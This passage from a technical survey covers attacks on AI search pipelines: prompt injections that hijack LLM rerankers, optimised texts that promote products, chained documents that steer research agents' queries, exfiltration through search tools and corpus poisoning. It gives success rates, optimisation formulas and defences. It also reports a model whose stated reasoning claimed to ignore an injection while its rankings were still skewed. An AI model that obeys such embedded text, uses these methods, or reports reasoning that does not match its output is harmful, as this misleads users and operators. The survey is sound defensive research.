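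The Qwen3 family fits this pattern less neatly. Replacing the task succeeded in 99.9% of pairwise trials on the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and less often on every larger Qwen3 model. Redefining relevance succeeded 75% of the time on the smallest model, 3% on the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 8% on the 8-billion version and 98% on the 14-billion version.

Qian and colleagues also found an exception in a small test with real web pages. They took the top ten Google results for ten queries, had Llama-3 models rank them in pairs, and added the redefinition to the page that came last. Across eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, the page's average rise ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.8 to 2.3 places with the 70-billion-parameter model. Whole web pages are much longer than the passages in the main trials, which might explain the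 reversal, but it is hard to tell from so few queries.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is a poor reranker. Gemma-3-1B resisted most injections, but its nDCG@10 on clean documents was only 0.233, less than half the score of BM25 alone.

The two teams disagree about how much the injection's position matters. Qian and colleagues called the weakness "position-agnostic" because injections at the start of a document also worked. In their own tests of Qwen3-32B in the pairwise format, however, the redefinition succeeded 95% of the time at the end of the passage and 59% at the start, and the replication found almost the same gap. Position mattered little in most other pairwise tests. In setwise tests, the redefinition typically succeeded against Qwen3 models about 20 percentage points more often when it came at the end. Cutting off long documents would therefore remove an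 injection placed at the end, where it works best, but the attacker could move it to the start and still succeed often.

Yin and colleagues also suggest that long documents dilute an injection. Attacks worked best on DBpedia, where entries average 50 words, and better on TREC-COVID (161 words) than on Touché-2020 (292 words). But these collections differ in more than length. SciFact documents are shorter than those in Touché-2020, averaging 214 words, yet attacks on them succeeded less often. Yin and colleagues attribute this to SciFact's grading, which has only two levels of relevance. Adding the same injection to short and long versions of the same documents would settle whether length matters, but they did not run that experiment.

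### What happened to whole rankings

Yin and colleagues measured how much injections degrade a full list of results, which can't be determined from success in a comparison of four passages. For each query, BM25 selected 100 documents and a setwise reranker ordered them, four at a time. The researchers added an injection to every candidate that human judges had graded as irrelevant and left the relevant ones unchanged. The table shows nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries for four of the fifteen models.

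| Reranker | No attack | Task replaced, text at end | Task replaced, text at start | Relevance redefined, text at end | Relevance redefined, text at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.172 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.152 | 0.299 | 0.197 | 0.376 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

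Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.729 to 0.074, leaving almost nothing relevant near the top of the ranking. Qian and colleagues had reported a similar drop for the older Llama-3-70B, from 0.743 to 0.074. In the replication, an injection at the end lowered scores significantly more than one at the start for 14 of the 15 models, by 0.11 on average. The score of Flan-T5-XL, an older model, hardly changed.

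Few attackers could create the conditions that produced these numbers. An attacker would have to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, and Yin and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. A seller with one listing could do far less damage to the list as a whole. If ten equally relevant documents filled the first ten places and a single irrelevant one took first place from them, the nDCG score would fall from 1 to 0.78.

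Yin and colleagues point out that attacked rerankers scored below BM25's 0.506, but they measured BM25 only on clean documents, not after adding the injections. Judging by its formula, BM25 might have scored higher with the injections, because the extra text lengthened only the irrelevant documents and probably contained few of the query's words, but the experiment did not test this.

The success rates in the four-passage trials are more informative for an attacker who controls one document. If the sorting algorithm arranges 100 documents in a tree and compares each document with the three below it, a document at the bottom must win four comparisons to reach the top. It would almost always succeed at GPT-4.1-mini's rate for the redefinition. At Qwen3-8B's 84%, it would succeed about half the time if the comparisons were independent.

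Even that estimate covers only the reranker. These frozen-context trials did not test whether the search would still have returned the altered document or whether the document would have influenced an answering model, so the success rate is not the probability that an attacker changes what a user reads.

### Why Flan-T5 may have resisted

Flan-T5 is a family of Google models with an encoder that reads the prompt and a separate decoder that writes the answer. The encoder's representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it. The other models in the replication have only a decoder, which processes text from left to right. Yin and colleagues tested Flan-T5 versions with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. In pairwise and setwise trials, the two injections succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, averaging about 3%. Neither version produced usable lists even without an attack,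 so the listwise rate of 0% does not measure resistance to the injections.

Yin and colleagues offer two untested explanations for why few injections worked on Flan-T5. Processing text in both directions may weaken the tendency to favour whatever comes last in the prompt. Flan-T5 was also trained early on to fill in missing stretches of text, which may have made it better at detecting passages that don't belong. The paper's own data give some reason to doubt the first explanation, because injections on Flan-T5 still worked more often at the end of a passage than at the start.

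Another possibility is that Flan-T5 has had less training in following instructions than newer models, and so tends to ignore commands in the middle of a passage. General incompetence can't be the reason, since Flan-T5-XL ranked clean documents nearly as well as Llama-3.3-70B did. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to train a new encoder-decoder model on instructions as heavily as current models are trained.

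Some evidence also suggests that the architecture alone offers little protection. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 experiments in which prompt text added to documents inflated the scores of monoT5, a reranker of the same general type as Flan-T5. Flan-T5 is a sensible candidate for anyone who wants a robust reranker now, but the evidence for its robustness comes from two models and two injections, and no one in these studies wrote an injection specifically for it.

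### Attacks that optimise the wording

Qian and colleagues' injections are fixed texts that anyone could paste into a document. Other attacks search by computer for wording that moves a particular model. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, add a short text *y* to a product description and adjust it to make this sum as small as possible:

$$E(y)=\lambda_1E_{\text{rank}}(y)+\lambda_2E_{\text{flu}}(y)+\lambda_3E_{\text{ngram}}(y)$$

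The ranking term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its list with the attacker's product. At a probability of 0.01 the term is 4.6, and at 0.9 it is 0.1. The fluency term grows when the text contains words to which the model assigns a low probability in context. The last term penalises phrases such as "top choice" that a keyword filter would catch. The weights λ were 50 for the ranking term, 1 for the fluency term and 5 for the last term.

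A program can't change a word by a small amount, so StealthRank works on a table of scores for every possible token at every position. It repeatedly shifts these scores in the direction that reduces the sum fastest, adding random noise to avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, it takes the token with the highest score at each position. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the direction.

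Tang and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and lists of eight or ten products. The target product's average rank was between 1.5 and 2.5. But the texts were fragile. In one case, changing a single word made the model omit the product it had ranked first.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, also use the model's weights but build the text one token at a time. At each position, a quick estimate based on the gradient shortlists 512 tokens. In a second stage, the program works out exactly how each of them affects the ranking and the readability, then picks one at random, with better tokens more likely. The weight on readability changes from word to word:

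$$w_{\text{read}}=\beta\,\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

*H* is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across tokens, and $H_{\max}$ is its maximum. When one token is far more likely than the rest, an odd word would stand out, so the weight is close to its maximum, β. When many words would fit, the weight falls and the program has more freedom to choose a token that improves the rank.

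In lists of ten products, the average rank without an attack is 5.5. This method brought it to between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and the type of product. Xing and colleagues also retested StealthRank with the products in random order, and it did worse than no attack in 7 of 12 tests. They attribute this to the original evaluation, which they say always placed the target last. But Tang and colleagues report placing the target at random positions in their evaluation, so something else must explain at least part of the gap.

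In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase and colleagues measured each attack's gain as the number of places a product rose, divided by the largest possible rise. They took StealthRank texts that had gained 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and rescored them with a shared script. The gain fell to 0.05, which in a list of ten is a rise of about half a place instead of about two. The shared script used a different chat template, product format and query wording, and took the median over ten random orders. Nimase and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

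In Nimase and colleagues' main comparison, the attacker had the weights of Llama-3.1-8B but didn't know the platform's ranking prompt. StealthRank gained 0.031 and the two-stage method 0.026, about a quarter of a place each. Optimising against the real prompt might give better results, but they leave that for others to test.

TAP, a tree search that used no model weights, did much better. An attacking LLM writes candidate texts, submits them to the ranker and develops the ones that rank best. TAP gained 0.179 and moved 24% of targets to first place, after an average of 74 runs of the ranker per target. Its advantage came from feedback from the deployed system, which a platform can partly control, for example by limiting how often one seller can edit a listing and check the result.

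Optimised texts are also less effective on models other than the one used to write them. Xing and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to write texts for camera listings, which had an average rank of 3.37 on that model but 5.76 on GPT-5.1. They describe this as "partial" effectiveness because StealthRank did slightly worse, at 5.95, but both results are worse than the 5.5 expected without an attack.

Optimised texts are not necessarily stronger than plain instructions, even when the attacker has the reranker's weights. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin and colleagues optimised texts on the same Qwen3-8B model that served as a listwise reranker. When they gave the attacked documents directly to the reranker, three gradient-based methods raised them from tenth place to about 9.3 on average, while a plain instruction redefining relevance raised them to about fourth.

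### Pointwise rerankers, reasoning and newer models

The nearest evidence on pointwise reranking comes from studies of LLMs as relevance judges, which also grade one passage at a time. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that many models graded random passages as relevant after researchers inserted the query's words into them. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), summaries received lower grades than the original passages, while longer rewrites raised the grades of passages that had scored poorly. None of these effects required giving the models an instruction. Scoring documents separately protects a rival's score, but it doesn't make the score of the attacker's own document trustworthy. It is still unknown how often a pointwise reranker would obey a direct request for a high grade.

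*Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes three rerankers trained to reason before they answer: Rank1 (pointwise), Rank-R1 (setwise) and ReasonRank (listwise). Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues included any of them in their tests. Reasoning might help a model notice an injection, or it might give the injection more steps to influence.

The most informative test of models released in 2026 is in *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026), where models recommended wireless earbuds after reading 40 documents. This is an answering model's task, but it resembles listwise reranking because the model compares many documents in one prompt and outputs an ordered list. Paeng added an injection to one of the four documents about a lesser-known brand and counted how often the brand's product ranked in the top two.

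The share rose from 17% to 40% with GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4 it rose from 24% to 82%, although in that test Paeng had also expanded the document to about three times its length. The same expanded document lowered the share with Opus to 14%. The Claude models never refused to answer, but they ranked other brands higher.

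The penalty extended beyond the document with the injection. When Paeng replaced that document with one about another brand, Opus still put the product in the top two in 28% of trials, based on the three remaining documents. When the document contained the injection along with exaggerated praise and other persuasive text, Opus never put the product in the top two in 50 trials. The model seems to have penalized the whole brand for the injection, although Paeng notes that the experiment can't rule out a simpler reaction to words the documents shared.

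A rival could exploit this reaction by publishing an injection in a review of a competitor's product. Paeng raises this possibility but did not test it against a live search system. The result also shows a weakness in the usual success rate, which counts only promotions. By that measure, Opus resisted the attack, even though text from a third party had pushed a product almost completely out of its recommendations.

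### Defences at the reranking stage

Paeng tried several changes to the prompt to undo this suppression. A general warning about manipulation raised Opus's rate from 8% to 12%, and a specific warning about injections raised it to 20%, compared with 54% on clean documents. Telling the model to judge by battery life, noise cancelling and other listed specifications raised the rate to 36%, and this worked about as well without any warning. On Sonnet, both warnings left the rate at or below the undefended 8%, while the list of criteria alone raised it to 22%. Including examples of clean and manipulated documents in the prompt did not help either model.

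Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help either. In one version, Opus had to state for each document whether it contained an injection. It found the injection in every trial, and in 96% of them it wrote that it would disregard the manipulation and judge the products on their merits. An operator who read only this reasoning would have thought the defence was working. However, Opus put the target in the top two in 4% of trials, compared with 72% when it reasoned with no injection present.

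Another option is to shuffle the candidates so that an attacker can't rely on a particular position. How much this lowers ranking quality on clean documents depends heavily on the model. In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a reranker called Perplexity v1.2 lost 0.130 in nDCG@10 when its 100 candidates arrived in random order, because it had relied on the order from the first search. Version 1.3 lost 0.049. For three models that ranked only 20 candidates in a pilot, the score changed by at most 0.016.

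Shuffling looks like weak protection against hostile text. Nimase and colleagues took the median rank over ten random orders in all their tests, and TAP still moved nearly a quarter of its targets to first place.

Training can address a different attack, in which the attacker controls the order of the candidates. *Ranked by Position* (2026) considers a shared reranking service whose clients submit lists of 25 candidates. A dishonest client can try different orders until a favoured item ranks high, without changing any document. The proposed defence penalises the model during training whenever its scores change with the order. A small weakness remains because the model can still take order into account when it runs. The training also doesn't teach the model to ignore instructions inside a document.

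To address that problem, Qian and colleagues suggest giving trusted prompts a separate, privileged channel and training rerankers on examples of the two injections, but they tested neither idea. Marking the boundaries of untrusted text is an obvious first step, but none of the attack studies discussed here reports measurements of how well it works in a reranker.

A platform can also screen each candidate separately and demote suspicious ones after ranking. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade product listings and web passages for five signs of persuasion, such as invented authority and attacks on named competitors. Two smaller checks looked for unnatural strings and inflated relevance. The team tested the system on 1,152 texts that argued for the attacker's item, either as a chain of reasoning or as a customer review. It flagged 90% of the reasoning texts,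 96% of the reviews and 1.2% of honest documents. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed an item into the top three.

Paraphrasing or shortening every document before ranking blocked a similar share on a smaller set of queries. But both methods did more damage to honest items: between 4.0% and 4.5% of these lost a top-three place, whereas the screening system displaced only 0.6%. The platform also could not use paraphrasing or shortening to tell which seller had cheated.

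Screening requires an extra LLM call for each candidate, and that LLM reads the attacker's text too. The attackers in the test didn't know about the defence, so they had no reason to try to evade it. Detection also varied by document type. The system caught 98% of the reasoning texts and all of the reviews on Amazon listings, but only 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews on web passages.

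## Experiments on query rewriting

Hostile text can reach a query rewriter through the user's question, earlier conversation, stored memory, or passages from a previous search. Most controlled experiments test hostile passages, in research agents that search repeatedly and write their own queries. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts 34 security studies of AI search by the stages they involve. Only nine involve planning, where an agent decides what to search for next, and none of them examines whether a seller could promote a product by influencing that decision. Researchers have hardly tested rewriters that run once before a search, such as HyDE or the component that turns a follow-up like "And for Bergen?" into a full question.

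### Retrieved passages that steer the next search

An agent that searches repeatedly writes each new query after reading earlier results. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) expresses one round as

$$(r_t,q_t)=\pi(Q,h_{t-1})$$

Here π is the agent, *Q* is the user's question, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history of reasoning, queries and passages before round *t*. The agent uses *Q* and $h_{t-1}$ to produce a reasoning step $r_t$ and the next query $q_t$. A hostile passage from round 1 is therefore part of the input the agent uses to produce the query in round 2.

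*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a chain of documents. The bait document matches a query the agent is likely to issue. It says the original question is invalid and recommends searching for an invented name. Only the attacker's documents contain that name, so the search returns one of them, which recommends another search. The last document tells the agent what to answer.

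The attacker in these tests could publish documents and watch the agent's queries, which some commercial products display, but had no access to the model or the retriever. For each query they observed, Choi and colleagues planted five documents that began with the query's text. An attack succeeded if the answer contained a harmful phrase chosen by the attacker. The table gives results in per cent for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The earlier attacks used the same number of documents and the same query matching.

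| Agent framework and model | Success of the strongest of five earlier attacks | Success of KidnapRAG | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers under KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 30 | 39 | 68 | 20 |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 16 | 64 | 75 | 20 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4 | 51 | 71 | 35 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9 | 23 | 68 | 46 |

The earlier attacks often failed because the agent read the hostile passage, detected the conflict and returned to the user's question. Repeated searching therefore gives some protection against a single hostile document. The chain of documents overcomes this protection by giving the agent a new task at every step. When Choi and colleagues merged the chain into one document, the attack's success rate fell from 51% to 6% with QwQ and from 39% to 12% with Qwen2.5.

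Another variation left out the last document, so the attack only steered the agent's searches. The attacker's phrase never appeared, but Qwen2.5's accuracy still fell from 68% to 24%, almost as far as under the full attack. QwQ's fell only from 71% to 61%. Depending on the model, sending an agent on irrelevant searches can therefore be enough to keep the user from getting the right answer.

How well the defences worked depended on the model. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, cut the attack success rate against Llama from 64% to 22%, but against Qwen2.5 only from 39% to 28%. A filter that removes suspicious documents after each search reduced the rate against QwQ to 10%, but the rate against Qwen2.5 was 47%, higher than with no defence.

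In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered an agent with arguments instead of commands. They used five documents, each containing an argument that leads from an uncontroversial premise to one step of a false narrative and builds on the conclusions of the others. If the agent reads some of these documents while planning, it may create a subtask about the narrative, and the search for that subtask tends to return more of the documents.

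The test used an open-source research agent, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the planner, on 25 questions. The hostile documents had to outrank real web pages to reach the agent. Pan and colleagues extracted 30 claims from each report and calculated

$$\text{PRISM}=\frac{\sum_c \text{infected}(c)\,w(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

where infected(*c*) is 1 if claim *c* matches a claim in the hostile documents and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* runs from 4 for a plain factual claim to 8 for one that frames the whole topic. A report with 20 clean factual claims and ten infected framing claims would score 80/160, or 50%, although only a third of its claims are infected.

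With five hostile documents, the score averaged 26.4%. It was highest for forecasts of trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%). With three hostile documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16% across four depths of research, which suggests that steering did not compound from round to round. With deeper research, openly slanted framing gave way to statements that looked like facts. The score does not distinguish the effect of altered searches from the effect of false documents that the agent would have found anyway.

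### Changing what the agent looks for

Luo and colleagues recorded the agent's queries as well as its conclusions. They built a collection of 360 pages about fictional products in 20 real categories, such as portable power stations. The agent searched the collection in three rounds with BM25, which returned four pages per query. The attacker, who did not know the queries, added three pages per category to try to make the third-best product the agent's top recommendation.

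Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding, which used three pages. One was a buying guide that agreed with the other reviews but introduced an invented measure of quality, said to matter more than the specifications. It didn't mention the attacker's product. The other two pages reported that the product led on this measure. Luo and colleagues compared the attack with three pages of ordinary promotion and with the same promotion plus an instruction to AI assistants. Each figure covers 100 runs across three models.

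| Attack | A later query names the invented measure, well-covered topics | Same, little-covered topics | Attacker's product is the top pick, well-covered topics | Same, little-covered topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Invented measure | 72% | 88% | 16% | 28% |

Most other pages contradicted the direct claim that the product was best, so the models rejected it, but no page contradicted the invented measure. On little-covered topics, the attacker's product became the top pick in 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash but only 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek mentioned the measure in every report but rarely based its ranking on it.

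Query steering contributed less to this than the 72% and 88% suggest. Ordinary queries in the first round had found the attacker's test results in 82% of runs on little-covered topics and 40% of runs on well-covered ones. When Luo and colleagues allowed only one round of search on well-covered topics, the attack succeeded in 5 of 80 runs with Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with 10 of 80 over three rounds. Later queries may have doubled the attack's success rate, but the numbers are small.

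BM25 offered no protection here, because an LLM wrote the queries. BM25 gives rare words more weight, so it favours terms that an attacker invents. In a collection of 363 pages, a word that occurs in three of them has a weight of 4.64, and a word that occurs in 21 has a weight of 2.83. Once the agent searches for the attacker's term, the attacker's pages are likely to come first.

Both teams tested a defence called root-query anchoring, but in different ways. Pan and colleagues put the user's question back into the prompt whenever the agent wrote follow-up queries, which lowered the infection score from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten questions. Luo and colleagues discarded follow-up queries whose vectors were too far from the original question. This removed 39% of the queries that named the invented measure, along with 9% of ordinary ones, but the attacker's product was the top pick in 20% of runs,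 the same as without the defence. Distance is a poor way to detect such queries because a query about an invented property of power stations is still about power stations.

An injection detector caught every page that contained an instruction but none of the pages about the invented measure. Asking the agent to cross-check its sources lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 8.8%. However, it also lowered the share of correct recommendations when there was no attack from 100% to 86.2%, largely because the agent more often recommended nothing.

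Luo and colleagues also tested a defence that tracks where the idea for a search came from. If only one site had mentioned a named concept, pages found by searching for that concept could not determine the agent's conclusion. This lowered the attack's success rate to 15% without reducing accuracy. But when the attacker mentioned the concept on a second site, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time with the defence and 18.8% without it.

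### Hostile text in the conversation or the question

Experiments with multi-turn conversations have mostly put the hostile text in documents. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a pipeline with a conversational rewriter, but the attack comes from poisoned documents that have to work despite the rewriting, and the conversation contains no hostile text.

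*One Shot Dominance* (2025) tested its poisoning attack with three rounds of relevant dialogue before the targeted question. With GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded on 61% of HotpotQA questions and 57% of questions from Natural Questions, clearly lower than the rates without dialogue. The dialogue may have supplied evidence for the correct answer. The final question kept its original wording, so the drop can't be attributed to query rewriting.

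A hostile turn is still a realistic threat. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites research by Kaya and colleagues in which eight of 17 chatbot plugins failed to protect the conversation history from tampering. Such tampering made prompt injection three to eight times as successful. The figures are for prompt injection in general, not altered searches, but a conversational query rewriter would read the same forged turns.

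An attacker may also be able to alter the user's query. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) appends a fixed text to any query. The text contains a question chosen by the attacker and an instruction to the answering model to answer it. The added question moves the query's vector toward passages planted for that question. A rewriter placed before the search might remove the added text as irrelevant, or might turn it into a cleaner query that serves the attacker better.

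An experiment could settle how exposed these rewriters are by giving a standalone rewriter the same final question after a clean conversation, one with harmless extra text, and one with a hidden instruction of the same length. The researchers would record the rewritten query, any private names in it, and the documents it returned. They could repeat the test on HyDE and keyword expansion with a hostile addition to the question, and on rewriters such as LameR and CSQE with a hostile passage among the first ten results. The closest existing evidence for LameR and CSQE comes from agents, which differ from these rewriters in choosing their own next step instead of performing a fixed task.

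### Private facts in outgoing queries

An agent can leak private information through its queries even when no one attacks its input. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches the web twice for a grocery company's traffic growth in 2020. The agent finds the figure, 15%, in the company's own files and uses it in a web search on the next question. Anyone who sees all three queries can infer the company's growth, although no single query states it.

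The benchmark has 1,001 chains of questions, most of which alternate between private company files and public web pages. An adversary model read only the agent's web queries and tried to recover private facts. A run counted as a leak if the adversary recovered at least part of a private fact. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

| Version of the agent | Chains answered entirely correctly | Runs that leaked |
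|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for accuracy | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for accuracy and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Trained for both, with a privacy warning in the prompt | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| Trained for both, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Accuracy training made leakage worse partly because the agent issued 7.4 web queries per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the adversary more information. The privacy-trained agent still issued 5.1 queries per chain, but it named the company in 16.8% of them, compared with 42.9% for the original agent. A privacy warning without training lowered leakage only to 25.5%, mainly by making the agent search less. Across the six open models that Gurung and colleagues tested, the warning's effect ranged from a large reduction in leakage to almost none.

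The 6.5% leak rate is probably too low. The model that judged leakage also supplied the labels for the privacy training, so the agent learned to avoid what that model labels as a leak. On a sample of 100 chains, the original judge found leaks in 7.3% of the privacy-trained agent's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 14.3%. But Gurung and colleagues describe the setting as a stress test, and its design pushes leak rates up. They wrote the questions so that web searches would depend on private facts, and their adversary saw every query in order.

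An attacker who controls a web page may obtain private facts even without observing the queries. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), hidden instructions on a page led an agent to look up internal company data and use its ordinary search tool to send a web request to the attacker's server, with the data in the address. In the earlier example of the unannounced merger, the attacker could learn the client's name this way without running a search engine.

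### Commands written for a database

*On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) was an early test of language models that write database commands. It tried injected questions on several systems, including ChatGPT and two online services. In one result the researchers didn't expect, a model asked about a table on the *Harry Potter* novels wrote the names of the four school houses into its response, although neither the question nor the table contained them. The names probably came from its training data. Checking the user's question for dangerous content therefore doesn't guarantee a safe command.

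*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023) examined web applications built with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting LLMs to other software, and found them "highly susceptible". Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) describe two of its attacks in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. In one, a website visitor asks in plain language for the entire table of users, the LLM writes the corresponding database command, and the application runs it. In the other, the attacker stores a record containing an instruction, and when someone later asks about job openings, the chatbot reports that there are none. This second attack is closer to an ordinary injection into the answering model, because the stored record changes the answer and not the command.

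Rules in the prompt against deleting or changing data didn't reliably stop these attacks, because attackers could override the rules with another injection. The application's database account had permission to read every table and run any type of command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the LLM in such cases usually passes an attack on to a weakness that already exists elsewhere. On that view, the account's permissions matter more than the choice of model.

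Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran five attack scenarios on seven models and found large differences in how often attacks got through, but they measured forged web requests rather than database commands. Neither their experiment nor the LangChain work shows how often an injection changes a metadata filter. A test could give the rewriter a conversation containing a hostile turn and count how often the filter loses its department condition or receives the wrong year.

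### Rewriting as a defence

Many poisoning attacks copy the expected question into the hostile document so that the search will find it. If the pipeline rewords the question before searching, the match might fail. In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an attack that needs two documents. Neither contains the false answer, but together they imply it. Each has the expected question in its heading and invented metadata at the end.

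Zhang and colleagues wrote the documents for the original questions, then searched with five reworded versions of each question. They used the embedding encoder Contriever and three collections of questions.

| Collection | Both documents retrieved | One retrieved | Neither retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MS MARCO | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
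| Average | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Rewording gave no protection here, probably because it kept the meaning of each question. The test doesn't cover BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question. Replacing "hotel" with "accommodation" in a question would remove a match with the attacker's document, but also with honest documents. The test also covers only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the answers changed.

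HyDE alters the query much more. A document that repeats the question would lose some of its advantage. A document that gives a false hotel limit might gain, because it resembles the answer HyDE invents, and a false amount may match that answer as well as the true one. These predictions follow from the method and still need to be tested by experiment.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) examined how far a query can change before an embedding search returns something else. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, they replaced readable queries with strings of 64 meaningless symbols and word fragments. A program changed one fragment at a time and kept each change that brought the string's vector closer to the original query's. The program had no access to the documents and couldn't copy meaningful words from the query.

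On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, the nonsense string returned the same top document as the original query in 53% to 64% of cases, depending on the encoder. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, it did so in 30% of cases with one of these encoders. Random strings rarely returned the original top document. A paraphrase changes the query much less than replacing it with nonsense, which helps explain why the InceptionRAG documents were still retrieved after paraphrasing. BM25 would probably find little with a nonsense string, because the string shares few meaningful words with any document.

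Gupta and colleagues are mainly concerned with a hostile user, who could use a disguised query to get past a safety filter that reads the text. An LLM rewriter might help the defender here, because it would have to interpret the nonsense query before the search, and any readable question it produced would probably have a different vector.

Attackers can also prepare for wording they can't predict. *MIRAGE* (2025) generates a cluster of likely questions from a source document and writes the poisoned version to suit them. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) words its planted memories to have the highest average similarity to a set of expected queries. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), the attacker adds text to a forum page that already turns up for many related questions.

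Hiding an agent's queries and reasoning from the attacker can make an attack somewhat harder. When Choi and colleagues did this, KidnapRAG's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 38% with QwQ but stayed at 23% with DeepSeek.

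## Attacks on keyword and embedding lookup

If the search stages don't use an LLM, an attacker has to write text that the lookup itself scores highly. This means choosing the right words for BM25, or finding text with the right vector for embedding lookup. Text chosen for its vector need not make sense to a human reader.

### Keyword stuffing

Spammers have long filled web pages with popular search words to make them look more relevant than they are. *FlippedRAG* (2025) treats copying an expected question into a document as a form of the same trick.

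As the Oslo example showed, each repetition of a word adds less to a document's BM25 score, because the term-frequency fraction, tf/(tf + $k_1B$), approaches 1. An attacker can raise the score more by including more of the query's words. With $k_1$ = 1.2 and a document of average length, two equally rare words that occur once each contribute as much as twelve occurrences of one of them.

Short documents also have an advantage. Abstracts in the SciFact collection average 214 words. If an attacker plants a document containing only a 12-word query, the length correction *B* is 0.29 (with *b* = 0.75) and the fraction is 0.74 for every query word. A genuine abstract of average length would have to contain each of those words four times to score higher. Adding a 60-word instruction lowers the planted document's score, as described earlier, but it still scores about as well as an average-length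 abstract that contains every query word twice.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested corpus poisoning on SciFact, which has 5,183 documents. For each of 300 queries, they planted five documents that contained the query and a sample instruction. BM25 returned at least one of them in the top ten for every query, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.662 to 0.255. Leaving out the instruction made no difference to BM25's score.

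Some spam detectors look for passages with an unusually high density of keywords. They should catch crude repetition, but may miss a single copy of a question because it can look like the heading of a legitimate FAQ entry.

### Passages aimed at a group of queries

Copying a question into a passage is less reliable against embedding lookup, and the attacker has to guess the question. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) developed an attack that targets many related queries with one passage. The attacker needs a sample of the queries and the encoder's weights, which are often public. The attacker can add passages to the collection but can't read it.

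Each planted passage starts with the attacker's message and ends with 100 tokens chosen by a program. The program looks for tokens that make this product as large as possible:

$$\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{q}\right)\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

Here *Q* is the sample of queries, **q** is the vector of one query and **p** is the vector of the planted passage. The part in brackets is the average query vector. Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.8, 0.4), and a passage in that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to both. If the second query were (0, 1), the highest similarity a passage could have to both would be 0.71. One passage can therefore match queries on a single topic more easily than a random mix of queries. An attacker with several passages sorts the sample into clusters and aims one passage at each.

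GASLITE starts with arbitrary tokens and improves them over 100 rounds. In each round, it uses gradients to estimate which replacements would help, averaging over 50 slightly altered versions of the text to make the estimate more reliable. It then tries up to 128 promising tokens at each of 20 positions and keeps the one that gives the highest exact similarity. It discards any sequence whose tokens would change when converted to text and tokenized again. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an older attack often failed because it skipped this check.

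They tested nine encoders on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages.

| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Queries with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on every encoder, always in first place |
| The topic and a sample of queries about it | 10 | more than 50% on six of nine encoders |
| A broad sample of queries on all subjects | 100 | 5% to 20% on most encoders |

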